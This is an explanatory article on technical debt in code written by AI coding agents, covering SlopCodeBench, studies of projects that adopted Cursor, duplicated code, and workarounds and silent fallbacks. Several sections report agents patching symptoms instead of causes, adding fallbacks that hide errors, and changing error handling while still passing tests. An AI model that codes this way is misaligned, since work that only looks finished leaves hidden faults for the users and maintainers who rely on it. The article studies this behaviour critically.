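Working code can become harder to change when each new feature goes into the same few functions. Pan and colleagues tested series of three mostly small changes, which left little room for this to happen. SlopCodeBench leaves more room because agents start with an empty directory and build a whole program in three to eight stages. Orlanski and colleagues measured the structure of the code after each stage. The revised benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total, and they ran it in Python on 15 models released between late 2025 and spring 2026.

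### Designing without knowing what comes next

Each specification describes only the program's outside behaviour, such as its commands, inputs and outputs. It names no functions or files, so the agent decides how to organise the code. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* explains that any internal hint would mask the effect of the agent's own design (the company helps fund the benchmark). The agent never sees the tests, so it has to work out the edge cases from the specification's text and examples. The standard prompt asks for a program that fully meets the current specification, and the prompt doesn't mention later changes.

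In the code-search problem described earlier, an agent that designs its first version only for Python has to rewrite it later to support other languages. The kinds of search change too. At first, each rule the user supplies is either fixed text or a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text.

At the third stage, rules can also describe code structure, with placeholders that stand for any single element. For example, the rule `$X == $X` finds every comparison of a value with itself. Plain text search can't do this reliably, so the program has to parse each language. Later, it also has to rewrite the code it finds and handle conflicting rewrites.

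At each of these stages, the agent can reorganise the search or add another branch to the existing function. Adding a branch is usually quicker. In one solution, the function that finds matches was 117 lines long by the fifth stage and contained nearly all of the complexity. It checked the kind of rule to prepare the search, then checked it again while going through the results.

### Structural erosion and verbosity

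Orlanski and colleagues call this concentration structural erosion. To measure it, they give each function *f* a mass, which combines its cyclomatic complexity (CC) with its number of source lines (SLOC):

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

The square root limits the influence of length. A function with four times as many lines and the same complexity has only twice the mass. Erosion is the share of the total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10:

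erosion = mass of functions with CC > 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Small | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Small | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |

Only the large function is above the threshold of 10, so erosion is 200 ÷ 250 = 0.8. That function has 19 decision points. If an agent splits it into four functions of 25 lines, three with five decision points and one with four, their complexities are 6, 6, 6 and 5. No function is then above the threshold, so erosion falls to 0.

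The program still makes the same decisions. The split helps only if a programmer can understand one of the four functions without reading the other three, and the formula doesn't measure that. Erosion is also a share of the program's total mass, so adding small functions with a combined mass of 150 to the original program would lower its erosion from 0.8 to 0.5, although the large function would be just as hard to change.

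The benchmark's other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other lines, match a known pattern of wasteful code, or both, with each line counted once. Snorkel AI counts 341 such patterns. One is hand-written code for picking the smaller of two values, which Python's `min()` already does. Another is `a < b and b < c`, which Python programmers can shorten to `a < b < c`. Lines like these are longer than necessary but hardly slow the next reader, so not all verbosity is technical debt.

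### How the programs changed

No model solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test for the current and earlier stages at 14.8% of stages. This strict score is weak evidence about code structure, because GPT-5.5 passed all of the current stage's own tests at only 28.1% of stages. It passed the core tests at 66.8% of stages, so many of its failures must have come from less central requirements, such as edge cases, which an agent can miss even in tidy code.

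The structure got worse, however. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%, mainly because of duplication. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function grew from 27.5 to 69.0. Programs naturally gain complexity as they gain features, but erosion would not have risen if the agents had put the new features into small functions.

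One extreme case is the `main()` function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for forge, a command-line program for managing computing resources. Over eight stages it grew from 38 lines to 240 and from a complexity of 13 to 92, which increased its mass about 18 times. At the first stage, it read the user's command-line options with argparse, Python's standard tool for the job. By the eighth, the agent had replaced argparse with a loop of its own. Users can write an option as `--role admin` or `--role=admin`, and the loop had a separate branch for each form, roughly like this:

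```python
if arg == "--role":
    role = args[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif arg.startswith("--role="):
    role = arg[len("--role="):]
    i += 1
```

The agent repeated this pair of branches for seven options without writing a shared helper function. With argparse, the single line `parser.add_argument("--role")` accepts both forms.

In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a stage rose by a factor of 2.2 from the start of a problem to the end, even though agents changed a much smaller share of the code at late stages (29.5%) than at early ones (97.4%). The increase resembles interest on a debt, but at a late stage the agent also has a larger program to read, and the task itself may be harder. Unlike Pan and colleagues' paired runs, this comparison is between late and early stages, so it can't separate the effect of debt from the effect of program size.

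Newer models solve only slightly more. Among the top nine entries on a later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict score, 16.3%. That is 32 of the 196 stages, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. The first two rows below come from Orlanski and colleagues and the others from the leaderboard:

| Model and effort setting | Passed all tests so far | Passed the current stage's tests | Erosion |
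|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Sol, extra high | 13.3% | 28.1% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 |

These scores depend on the harness as well as the model. In the original experiments, GLM 5.1 had a strict score of 9.7% in Claude Code and 5.6% in OpenCode, another harness.

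### Agents' programs and human projects

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects in the same way. The latest versions of these projects had an average erosion of 0.34, half the agents' average of 0.68, and an average verbosity of 0.19, compared with 0.44 for the agents. Erosion varied little with popularity, averaging 0.33 in projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in those with at least 10,000.

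But the agents' programs were new, while the human projects had longer histories and some were very large. One big function can hold most of the mass in a small program, but it would barely affect the score of a program with thousands of others. The human sample also includes only projects that people still maintain, so it leaves out any that developers abandoned because the code had become unworkable. A fairer comparison would have people write the same 36 programs, or match each agent's program with a human project of the same age and size.

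AI-written code in the human projects could bias the comparison the other way. Among the 321 projects with enough commits before and after January 2024, the typical project's erosion rose by 0.014 after that date, which is much smaller than the 0.34 gap between the two groups.

Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew five times faster in the agents' programs, by 0.026 per stage compared with a median of 0.005 per step in the human histories. However, stages and steps can cover different amounts of work. Each stage adds a whole set of features, while each step runs from one commit to the next in a random sample of up to 30 per project, and may cover anything from a one-line correction to months of work. The direction of change depends less on the size of the steps. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects, though the human figure covers only 196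 of the 473 projects.

A project can succeed with fairly high erosion. SciPy, a widely used library for scientific computing, scores 0.44, and the machine-learning library Transformers scores 0.47, the same as Claude Fable 5.1's programs. Most agents in the table score well above that.

### Does erosion predict failure?

If erosion makes programs harder to extend, agents should do worse at a stage when the previous one left badly eroded code. Orlanski and colleagues tested this by correlating properties of the code with the results of the next stage. A correlation of 0 means no consistent relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

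| Property of the code | Correlation with next stage's pass rate | Correlation with next stage's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Number of lines | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicted whether the next stage would pass. Line count was a better predictor of both success and cost. The researchers also tried nine versions of the erosion metric, with complexity thresholds of 8, 10 and 12 and different weights for length. The best had a correlation of −0.14 with the pass rate, still weaker than line count's. Erosion had a small positive correlation with cost, but erosion and length both tend to increase over the stages, so length could explain that correlation.

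The differences between models also suggest that less eroded code does not by itself mean better results. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same strict score but erosion scores of 0.75 and 0.47. At its higher effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote much less eroded code but solved slightly fewer stages. In the original experiments, prompts that reduced erosion did not raise strict scores either. Patel and colleagues had also found that function complexity did not predict which version of a codebase an agent would fail on.

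Bad structure may still do harm that these results don't capture. Agents fail most stages on the new requirements alone, which leaves little room for bad structure to lower their success rate. The correlations also relate structure only to results at the next stage, and a poor design might cause trouble much later, when it can't accommodate a new feature. A 240-line function with 91 decision points is also hard for a person to review, whether or not it makes the agent fail. The benchmark shows that agents concentrate complexity as they extend their programs, but it provides hardly any evidence that this concentration causes their failures.

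### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Benchmark programs have no users or human developers, so their decay may differ from that of real projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, studied 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor settings file, and most adoptions fell between August 2024 and March 2025. The main analysis compares 801 adopters, month by month, with 1,172 projects that had similar activity and the same main programming language but had not adopted Cursor.

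The analysis uses difference-in-differences. It estimates how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, based on the project's own past and on what happened to the other projects in the same months. It treats the gap between this estimate and the actual outcome as Cursor's effect. This is valid only if adopters and the other projects would have followed parallel trends without Cursor. Their trends did not differ significantly before adoption.

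In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. The effect on the code lasted longer. Warnings from SonarQube, a tool that checks code for likely problems, averaged 30% above the expected level, and total cognitive complexity 41.6% above it. In their discussion, He and colleagues also mention a 25% increase, which doesn't match their results table. The effects were stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings made at least 80% of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor was responsible.

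Much of the increase came from the projects having more code. In a second model with stronger controls for codebase growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%.

The size of the main effect also depends on the statistical method. He and colleagues estimated it in three ways, which gave increases in complexity of 41.6% and 26.0% and a decrease of 3.8%. The last estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% interval from about −23% to +20%, which includes the 9% increase but not the 41.6%. That method analyses each month's adopters separately, and many of these groups contained fewer than 100 projects. He and colleagues prefer the method that gave 41.6% because it pools more data and avoids a known bias in the one that gave 26.0%, but they advise caution about all their findings on code quality. An increase of around 9% beyond what growth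 explains is plausible but unconfirmed.

Total complexity also doesn't measure how complexity is spread across functions. A project that doubles its number of small functions roughly doubles its total complexity without any erosion. The nearest evidence on large functions is a sample of SonarQube warnings from the adopting projects. After adoption, new warnings about complexity, such as overcomplicated functions and deep nesting, rose from 7.6 to 22.9 per project per month, a faster increase than the roughly 84% rise in new warnings of all kinds. However, the sample includes only the warnings the researchers could recover, and it has no comparison group.

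He et al. found that projects added less code after their complexity rose, and considered whether this explained why Cursor's speed gain vanished. They estimated that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain, and it rose far less than that. They think many developers probably also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Consistent with this, projects added more code than expected in months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings.

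Cursor's agent was also new at the time, having come out in November 2024, so the earliest adopters began with a less autonomous tool. A follow-up study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), looked at projects that received pull requests from agents such as Codex and Claude Code, mostly from the spring and summer of 2025 onwards. Cognitive complexity rose by 34.9% in 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI editor and by 42.9% in 117 that had already used one.

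Projects that had already used an AI editor added no more code than expected after they started using agents, so extra code probably doesn't explain their rise in complexity. But Agarwal and colleagues had only 73 comparison projects for this group, and its complexity was already significantly elevated two months before the first agent pull request, so some of the increase began before the agents could have caused it.

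## Duplicated code and missed reuse

An agent may write new code for something the program can already do instead of calling the existing code. Programmers call these copies clones and sort them into four types by how they differ. Each example below is a clone of the line `total = price * count`, although detection tools normally look for longer passages.

| Type | Difference from the original | Example |
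|---|---|---|
| Exact (type 1) | Only spacing or comments | `total = price * count  # before tax` |
| Renamed (type 2) | Names or fixed values | `cost = rate * hours` |
| Near-miss (type 3) | Some statements added, removed or changed | The original line, then `total = round(total, 2)` |
| Rewritten (type 4) | Different code that does the same job | `total = sum([price] * count)` |

A tool can find exact clones by comparing text. To find renamed clones, it first replaces names and constants with placeholders, and to find near-miss clones, it allows some differences. For most systems, the detector built for *Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2009) looked for passages of at least ten statements and allowed up to five differences. These methods compare how code is written, so they often miss rewritten clones. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026)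 argues that language models are especially likely to produce rewritten clones, whereas people often copy and paste.

### How a fix misses a copy

Suppose an agent builds a customer database in three stages. At the first, it imports customers from a file and writes a function to tidy their phone numbers. At the second, it adds a sign-up form, overlooks the existing function and writes another:

```python
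# Stage 1: import customers from a file
def clean_phone(text):
    return text.replace(" ", "").replace("-", "")

# Stage 2: add a sign-up form
def normalise_number(raw):
    return "".join(c for c in raw if c not in " -")
```

Both functions turn `020 7946-0000` into `02079460000`, so the tests pass. At the third stage, a user reports that the import doesn't recognise numbers with brackets, such as `(020) 7946 0000`. The agent changes `clean_phone` to remove brackets too, which fixes the import. But the sign-up form still keeps the brackets, so a customer who is in the file and also signs up gets two records. Searching for `clean_phone` would not have found the second function. If the agent had called `clean_phone` at the second stage, its later fix would have covered both the import and the form.

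Juergens and colleagues studied how often copies of code become inconsistent in five systems written by people, three in C#, one in Java and one in Cobol. They found 1,427 groups of clones. In 724 groups, the copies differed by more than names and constants. The systems' developers judged that 203 of these groups differed by accident and that 107 of the 203 contained a fault. Seventeen of the faults could crash the program or lose data, and another 44 caused misbehaviour visible to users. In one case, a function checked for missing input but its near-identical copy did not, so the copy could crash.

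These numbers don't show how many faults the same programmers would have made without clones. A later study of three Java systems, *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016), found faults in 17% of near-miss clones, but the developers had changed most of these clones together and had fixed half of the faults consistently. In the study by Juergens and colleagues, accidental differences were least common in the Cobol system, whose maintainers routinely searched for copies of the code they were working on. So clones seem to do less harm when the person changing them knows they exist. An agent can search for copies too, but a text search is unlikely to find a copy that has been rewritten.

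Repetition is harmless when the copies have no reason to change together. In the table above, `cost = rate * hours` might calculate wages, which should stay the same when a shop changes its prices. If a programmer merged the two calculations into one function and the shop later introduced bulk discounts, the function would need an extra option to keep the discounts out of the wages. Merging code before it is clear that the copies follow the same rule is called premature abstraction. Each new exception adds another option, and the shared function can become harder to change than the copies were. The two phone functions do have to agree, because the program compares their results, but a clone detector can't distinguish them from harmless repetition.

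### Why agents write code that already exists

To reuse a function, an agent has to find it and work out how it handles unusual input. If the agent changes the function, it could break other code that calls it. Writing ten new lines takes seconds and avoids these problems. Reused and duplicated code can both pass the tests, and later stages usually require new behaviour, so the agent is rarely asked to merge the copies.

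*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents looked at existing functions and whether they called them. Its benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 series of five stages, built on five Python libraries. Each stage asks for three new functions, and the reference solution calls existing ones. The instructions list the functions the agent wrote at earlier stages and encourage it to reuse them, but they don't name the relevant library functions. The study tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, in two harnesses.

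Agents looked at the code of 83.6% of the relevant library functions in the first stage, but only 35.4% in the fifth. Their use of these functions fell much less, by at most 9 percentage points for any combination of model and harness, perhaps because they copied the calls from their own earlier code.

The share of their own functions that the agents called fell from 83.9% at the second stage to 69.1% at the fifth, even though they viewed almost all of these functions at every stage. Failure to find the code therefore can't explain why they neglected it. However, a function counted as viewed if the agent had seen just one line of it, so the agent may not have understood what it did.

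Ma and colleagues counted an existing function as reimplemented if the agent's new code called at least 80% of the functions that the existing function relied on, but not the existing function itself. After the first stage, 13.8% of the series contained a reimplementation, and by the fifth, 50.8% did. These percentages are cumulative, so they can't fall. A constant 13.8% risk at every stage would produce about 52% by the fifth, so the increase doesn't show that agents became more likely to duplicate code.

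In another experiment, Ma and colleagues varied what they told one model, Qwen3.7-plus, about its earlier work:

| Information about earlier work | Own functions reused | Series with a reimplementation by the fifth stage | Stages resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 89.3% | 30.4% |
| List of functions, with encouragement to reuse them | 67.8% | 69.3% | 30.4% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 94.7% | 27.7% |

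The short list more than doubled reuse, while the full code made no difference. Only the list came with encouragement, so that may explain part of its effect. The resolve rate hardly changed, which suggests that the extra copies did little harm within five stages. But RepoReuse's tasks only add new functions and never fix old ones, so it doesn't test the situation in which copies cause the most trouble.

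Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, tested whether AI systems follow a program's existing design. They wrote 21 small C++ problems and checked each solution with ordinary tests and a structural check. They ran 23 configurations of models from early 2026 or earlier, 11 as agents and 12 without tools. Three of the problems were mainly about reuse. In one, the existing code offered a clear path for the change, and 22 configurations passed, but none passed either of the other two.

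One of the unsolved problems requires a filter that users can type on one line, such as `status=open, priority=3`. The program can already interpret and validate filters, so a good solution converts the new form into the existing one and passes it to the existing code. The structural check rejects solutions that appear to contain a second validator. In the other unsolved problem, which requires refactoring before reuse, 16 configurations passed the ordinary tests but failed the structural check.

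These checks can fail code for duplication that is unlikely to do much harm. In another problem, an `add` function has to support more number types over three steps. Seventeen configurations passed the tests but failed the structural check because they wrote a separate definition for each type instead of one general definition. Each copy contains only `return a + b`, so it is unlikely to need a fix. The checks also search for particular text patterns, so they could reject a sound solution that the researchers had not anticipated.

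### Duplication in larger programs and real projects

SlopCodeBench (Orlanski et al.) found that structural duplication increased by 96% relative to program length, while the density of other wasteful patterns increased by only 0.3%. Its method finds code with the same structure, so it probably misses many copies that have been rewritten.

Huang and colleagues looked for rewritten clones in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building AI agents. They used a model to turn each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for code with similar meaning. For each pull request, they recorded the highest similarity between any new function and any existing one, with 1 as the maximum. This score averaged 0.29 for agents' pull requests and 0.15 for people's.

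These scores measure resemblance and don't count clones. An average of 0.29 is far from a perfect match, and similar functions can do different jobs. A pull request with more new functions also has more chances of a high score. The result suggests that agents wrote more code resembling existing code, but it comes from a single project.

Agarwal and colleagues used comparison projects and found no clear increase in duplication after projects began accepting agents' pull requests. The density of duplicated lines rose by 7.9% in projects with no sign of earlier AI editor use (95% interval roughly −1% to +18%) and fell by 0.9% in projects that had used one. Neither change was statistically significant. Human review may have kept duplicated code out of these projects, or the agents may have written clones that SonarQube, the tool used to measure duplication, does not detect.

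GitClear reports a much larger increase, though it sells tools for measuring programmers' work and so has a commercial interest in concern about code quality. According to the technology publication LeadDev, GitClear analysed 211 million changed lines from private repositories and 25 large open-source projects. GitClear's *AI Research Background* reports that copied and pasted lines rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025, while moved lines fell from 25% to under 10%. An earlier GitClear report, Harding (2024), defined moved lines as lines that a programmer cuts and pastes into a new file or function, which often happens during refactoring.

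The 2025 values may be projections, since GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) describes data for 2020 to 2024 with projections for 2025. Duplication rose as AI tools spread, but GitClear has no control group, so the tools' effect can't be separated from that of other changes in the projects or in how people worked.

### Asking agents to merge copies

Agents rarely refactor specifically to remove duplication. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified the purpose of 3,461 commits in which agents set out to refactor Java code. Removing duplication was the main purpose of 1.1%, compared with 13.7% in earlier data on human developers. The real gap may be smaller, because a model gave each commit only one purpose and labelled 52.5% "maintainability", which could include removing copies. The typical refactoring commit left the number of known design flaws unchanged.

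Once somebody has identified the copies, removing them is more routine. It involves writing a shared function, replacing each copy with a call to it, and running the tests. Agents do fairly well at refactoring when the instructions are this precise. *CodeTaste* (2026) cites an accuracy of 75% for GPT-5.1 Codex on SWE-Refactor, one benchmark of this kind, but points out that these benchmarks don't test whether an agent can decide for itself what needs refactoring. Kent Beck, in *Augmented Coding*, recommends running a copy/paste detector on AI-written code and refactoring what it finds. This makes the copies easier to find, at least those the detector recognises.

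Copies spread across several files are harder to remove. *SmellBench* (2026) inserted design flaws into clean code from real repositories and asked agents to remove them. The best combination, the Qwen Code agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only 50.34 for removal, partly because agents focused on nearby code and missed connections between files. That model dates from 2025, and duplication is only one kind of design flaw, so the score is weak evidence of how well current agents merge duplicated code.

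A merge must also preserve the program's behaviour. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes tasks in which agents must consolidate duplicated logic, remove the obsolete code and keep existing tests passing. But those tests may not cover the merged code. *Code Clone Refactoring in C# with Lambda Expressions* (2025) evaluated a method that merges clones by fixed rules, without AI. It classified 35% of 2,217 clone pairs as suitable for merging. Of the cases it refactored, 32% compiled and passed the tests, and another 29% compiled but had no tests covering the changed code.

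Near-miss clones carry an extra risk because the difference between the copies may be a mistake or a deliberate exception. In the systems that Juergens and colleagues studied, most differences appeared to be deliberate. An agent that merged all of those clones into identical code would have fixed some faults but also removed behaviour that the developers wanted.

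## Workarounds, silent fallbacks and stale fixes

Some differences between copies are workarounds for a fault that nobody traced to its cause. These workarounds usually pass the tests, so the next agent starts from code that seems to work.

Suppose a shop's program reads prices from its suppliers' data feeds. One supplier, Acme, gives prices in pence, but the function `read_feed` treats every price as pounds, so a lamp that costs £24.99 appears at £2,499. Instead of correcting `read_feed`, an agent adds a special case where the wrong price appears:

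```python
def get_price(item):
    price = read_feed(item)
    if item.supplier == "Acme":
        price = price / 100
    return price
```

This is a workaround, a change that avoids a symptom and leaves its cause in place. The shop's website now shows the right price, but the stock report calls `read_feed` directly and still values the lamp at £2,499. The next supplier that uses pence will need a special case too.

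A silent fallback is a default value that replaces an error without alerting anyone:

```python
def get_price(item):
    try:
        return read_feed(item)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If the feed is down, the shop gives the lamp away. Without the fallback, the program would stop with an error and somebody would look into it.

A stale fix stays in the code after its reason has gone. Suppose `read_feed` once returned negative prices for items that were out of stock, and an agent added a guard:

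```python
if price < 0:
    price = 0
```

Another agent later corrects `read_feed` but leaves the guard, which now does nothing. A year later, the shop starts recording discount vouchers as items with negative prices. The guard sets those prices to zero, and customers lose their discounts. Workarounds can go stale too. If somebody changes `read_feed` to convert pence, the special case for Acme divides the price by 100 a second time and the lamp costs 25p.

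### Symptoms and causes

Agents can find the right part of a program and still fix the wrong thing. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 SWE-bench bugs that needed only small fixes but that no agent had solved. The best agents found the right file every time, but in ten cases they patched a symptom or misjudged how far the fix should reach. In matplotlib, a Python plotting library, one bug doubled a figure's resolution when a user reloaded it on certain Macs. An agent adjusted the scaling in four files that display figures, while the developers changed three lines in the code that saves them. Because the study included only bugs that every agent had failed to fix, it doesn't show how common symptom patches are.

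Patching a fault only where its symptom appears can also leave other ways to trigger it. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a security flaw in a compiler that caused a crash in the virtual machine running the compiled code. The agent added a check where the crash occurred, but the check protected only one of several routines that read the same kind of data.

*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a researcher's account mostly about Claude Opus 4.5, reports that the agent would often name the root cause, explain that fixing it was a lot of work, and then choose the simplest fix further downstream.

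The evidence on silent fallbacks in everyday use is mostly anecdotal. The blog post *beware llms pathological guardrailing* gives an example in which a function returns 0 when a database query fails. The function logs a warning, but the calling code can't distinguish a real 0 from a failed query. In *The Coming Loop*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) says that agents add fallbacks instead of making bad states impossible, and that he has seen very little improvement. In a talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Ronacher imagined a program that carries on after failing to read its configuration, and has already written incorrect records to the database when somebody discovers the mistake two hours later.

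### When a workaround is the right choice

A workaround makes sense when the shop can't fix the cause. If Acme's server sends wrong prices, for example, the shop still has to charge the right amount today. A workaround can also make sense during an outage, when restoring service may matter more than understanding the fault, or when the shop is about to replace the whole import system and a proper repair may not be worth the time.

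Fallbacks can be right too, if the default is harmless and the user can see it. For example, a website that can't load someone's photo can show a grey outline instead, but there is no such default for a price it can't load.

A good workaround is documented with its reason and the condition for removing it. *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt* (Maipradit, Lin and colleagues, 2020) quotes a comment from Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, that marks a workaround for removal once developers resolve issue HADOOP-11938. Anyone who finds the comment can check whether the issue has been resolved.

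### The same task on human and agent code

If agents' working code contains hidden problems like these, later tasks should go worse on it than on human code that passes the same tests. Patel and colleagues built a framework called CodeThread to measure this, using 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. For each task, they deleted the bodies of some functions and asked an agent to rewrite them from a detailed description, which a model had produced from the original code. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests of existing behaviour and failed all the tests for the benchmark's original issue. The same model then attempted that issue twice, once with the developers' functions in place and once with the agent's.

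The table gives the change in success, in percentage points, when the agent worked on agent-written functions. It covers the 406 tasks for which all four models had produced a valid first step:

| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
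| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The differences range from −13.1 to +6.2 points, but several mean little because each amounts to a single task. These include the 6.2-point gain on FeatBench and every difference on SWE-bench Multilingual. The 13.1-point loss is more substantial, at 34 of 259 tasks. Across the whole table, success falls from 51.2% on the developers' functions to 45.8% on the agents', a loss of 5.5 points. GPT-5 completed 187 tasks on each.

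Patel and colleagues ran each task only once per version, and an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even with identical code. However, chance should affect both versions equally. Of the 454 cases in the full dataset where an agent succeeded on only one version, 64.3% were successes on the developers' code, a split that chance is unlikely to produce.

### Changed checks and error handling

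To look for causes, the researchers had a model compare the agents' functions with the originals and label differences in behaviour. They were most interested in cases where the agent had added or removed an input check, substituted a default value, or handled errors differently. They then fitted a logistic regression to 405 of the one-sided cases to estimate how each property changed the odds that the agent failed on the agent-written version but not on the developers'.

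A changed input check or error-handling rule predicted the outcome, with an odds ratio of 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92), but the static metrics of the rewritten functions did not. That odds ratio would raise a 60% probability to about 73%. Failures on agent code were also more likely on easier tasks and when the agent's second change added more lines to the agent code than to the developers' code.

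In a C program that manages a cluster of servers, the developers' function returned zero when an operation failed, so the calling code could react. The agent's version checked the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the message and carried on. A test for the next task then failed. In a TypeScript program, the agent gave a menu option a `disabled` property that the original lacked, and clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. At the second step, the agent copied the property to a new option, and all nine new tests failed.

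However, the regression explains very little of the overall pattern. Its McFadden R² is 0.069, on a scale where 0 means the predictors are useless and 1 means the model is perfect. The labels seem sound. A human check confirmed the relevant distinction in 48 of 50 labels, and labels from a second model gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

The researchers also had a model examine 262 cases in which the agent failed only on the agent-written version and that version differed from the original in more than style. These cases covered all kinds of code differences, not only changed checks and error handling. The difference remained unchanged after the second step in 85.9% of cases, which is unsurprising because nobody had asked the agent to revisit its earlier work. In 20.6% of cases, the model judged that the difference had persisted and was related to the failing test. It judged 74.4% of the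 failures unrelated to the difference, and their cause is unknown.

Some of the related failures are better described as hidden bugs than as code debt. A menu option that no longer opens its dialog box is broken, even if no test had checked it. Patel and colleagues still call the two versions functionally equivalent because both pass the existing tests.

### Why SWE-Maintain found no loss

Pan and colleagues found no loss in strict success once the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, and their interval excluded an average loss of more than about half a point. CodeThread's average loss is 5.5 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The studies differ in several other ways:

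| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 78, in ten languages | 50, all in Python and mostly small |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 |
| Agent's earlier work | Functions rewritten from a description | Bug fixes, features and other real changes |
| Link between the tasks | The later task builds on the rewritten functions | 55 of 200 later tasks are independent of the earlier ones |
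| Pairs of runs compared | 1,624 on shared tasks | 619 |

Task size probably matters. SWE-bench Pro contains long changes to professional codebases, often across several files. In CodeThread, agents lost 6.8 points on SWE-bench Pro and 3.2 points on the other three benchmarks combined. Most developer patches in SWE-Maintain change a single file. Newer models may also write safer code, which would fit the average loss of only 1 point that Cuadron and Gupta found. But their projects were also small, so their result fits both explanations.

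CodeThread's choice of reference code may exaggerate the loss. Each issue concerns the developers' functions, so a bug report describes how those functions fail, and an agent's rewrite may fail for a different reason. The models' training data may also include the original code and its repair. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour the developers' code in their own study. For either reason, a rewrite by another human programmer might do just as badly.

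Both studies also had to select their cases. CodeThread excludes any rewrite that already passes some of the tests for the next issue. If that issue is a bug, this removes rewrites that avoided the bug, which may include some of the agents' best work. On SWE-bench Verified, between 186 and 233 of the 441 tasks remained after all the filters, depending on the model. SWE-Maintain's comparison has the opposite weakness, because it keeps only the easier tasks that followed an agent's successes.

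SWE-Maintain is also less precise than its headline result suggests. Measured only by success on the new task, ignoring whether old behaviour still works, agents did 1.1 points worse on their own working code (interval −3.8 to +1.6), so a small loss is still possible. The most plausible reading of both studies is that working agent code does little harm to small later tasks and somewhat more to large ones, though neither tested this directly.

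A better experiment would use large projects and current models, and run each later task several times from four versions of the same earlier change:

- the developers' version
- a version by another person
- the agent's version
- the agent's version with the developers' input checks and error handling restored

All four would have to pass the same tests. If agents did as badly on the other person's version as on the agent's, the cause would be a mismatch with the original code, not the quality of agents' work. If restoring the checks removed the loss, the cause would be silent changes in behaviour.

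### How long the debt lasts in real projects

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tracked problems in AI-written code through the history of 6,299 GitHub projects. They found 302,579 commits that carried the name or email address of one of five AI tools, and ran code-checking software on the changed files before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 464,900 problems the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the project's latest version.

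| Time since the commit | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Old problems were about as likely to remain as recent ones. Developers may have removed most problems early and left the rest alone, or the age groups may contain different kinds of projects. A problem also counts as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file, so its disappearance doesn't mean anyone repaired it.

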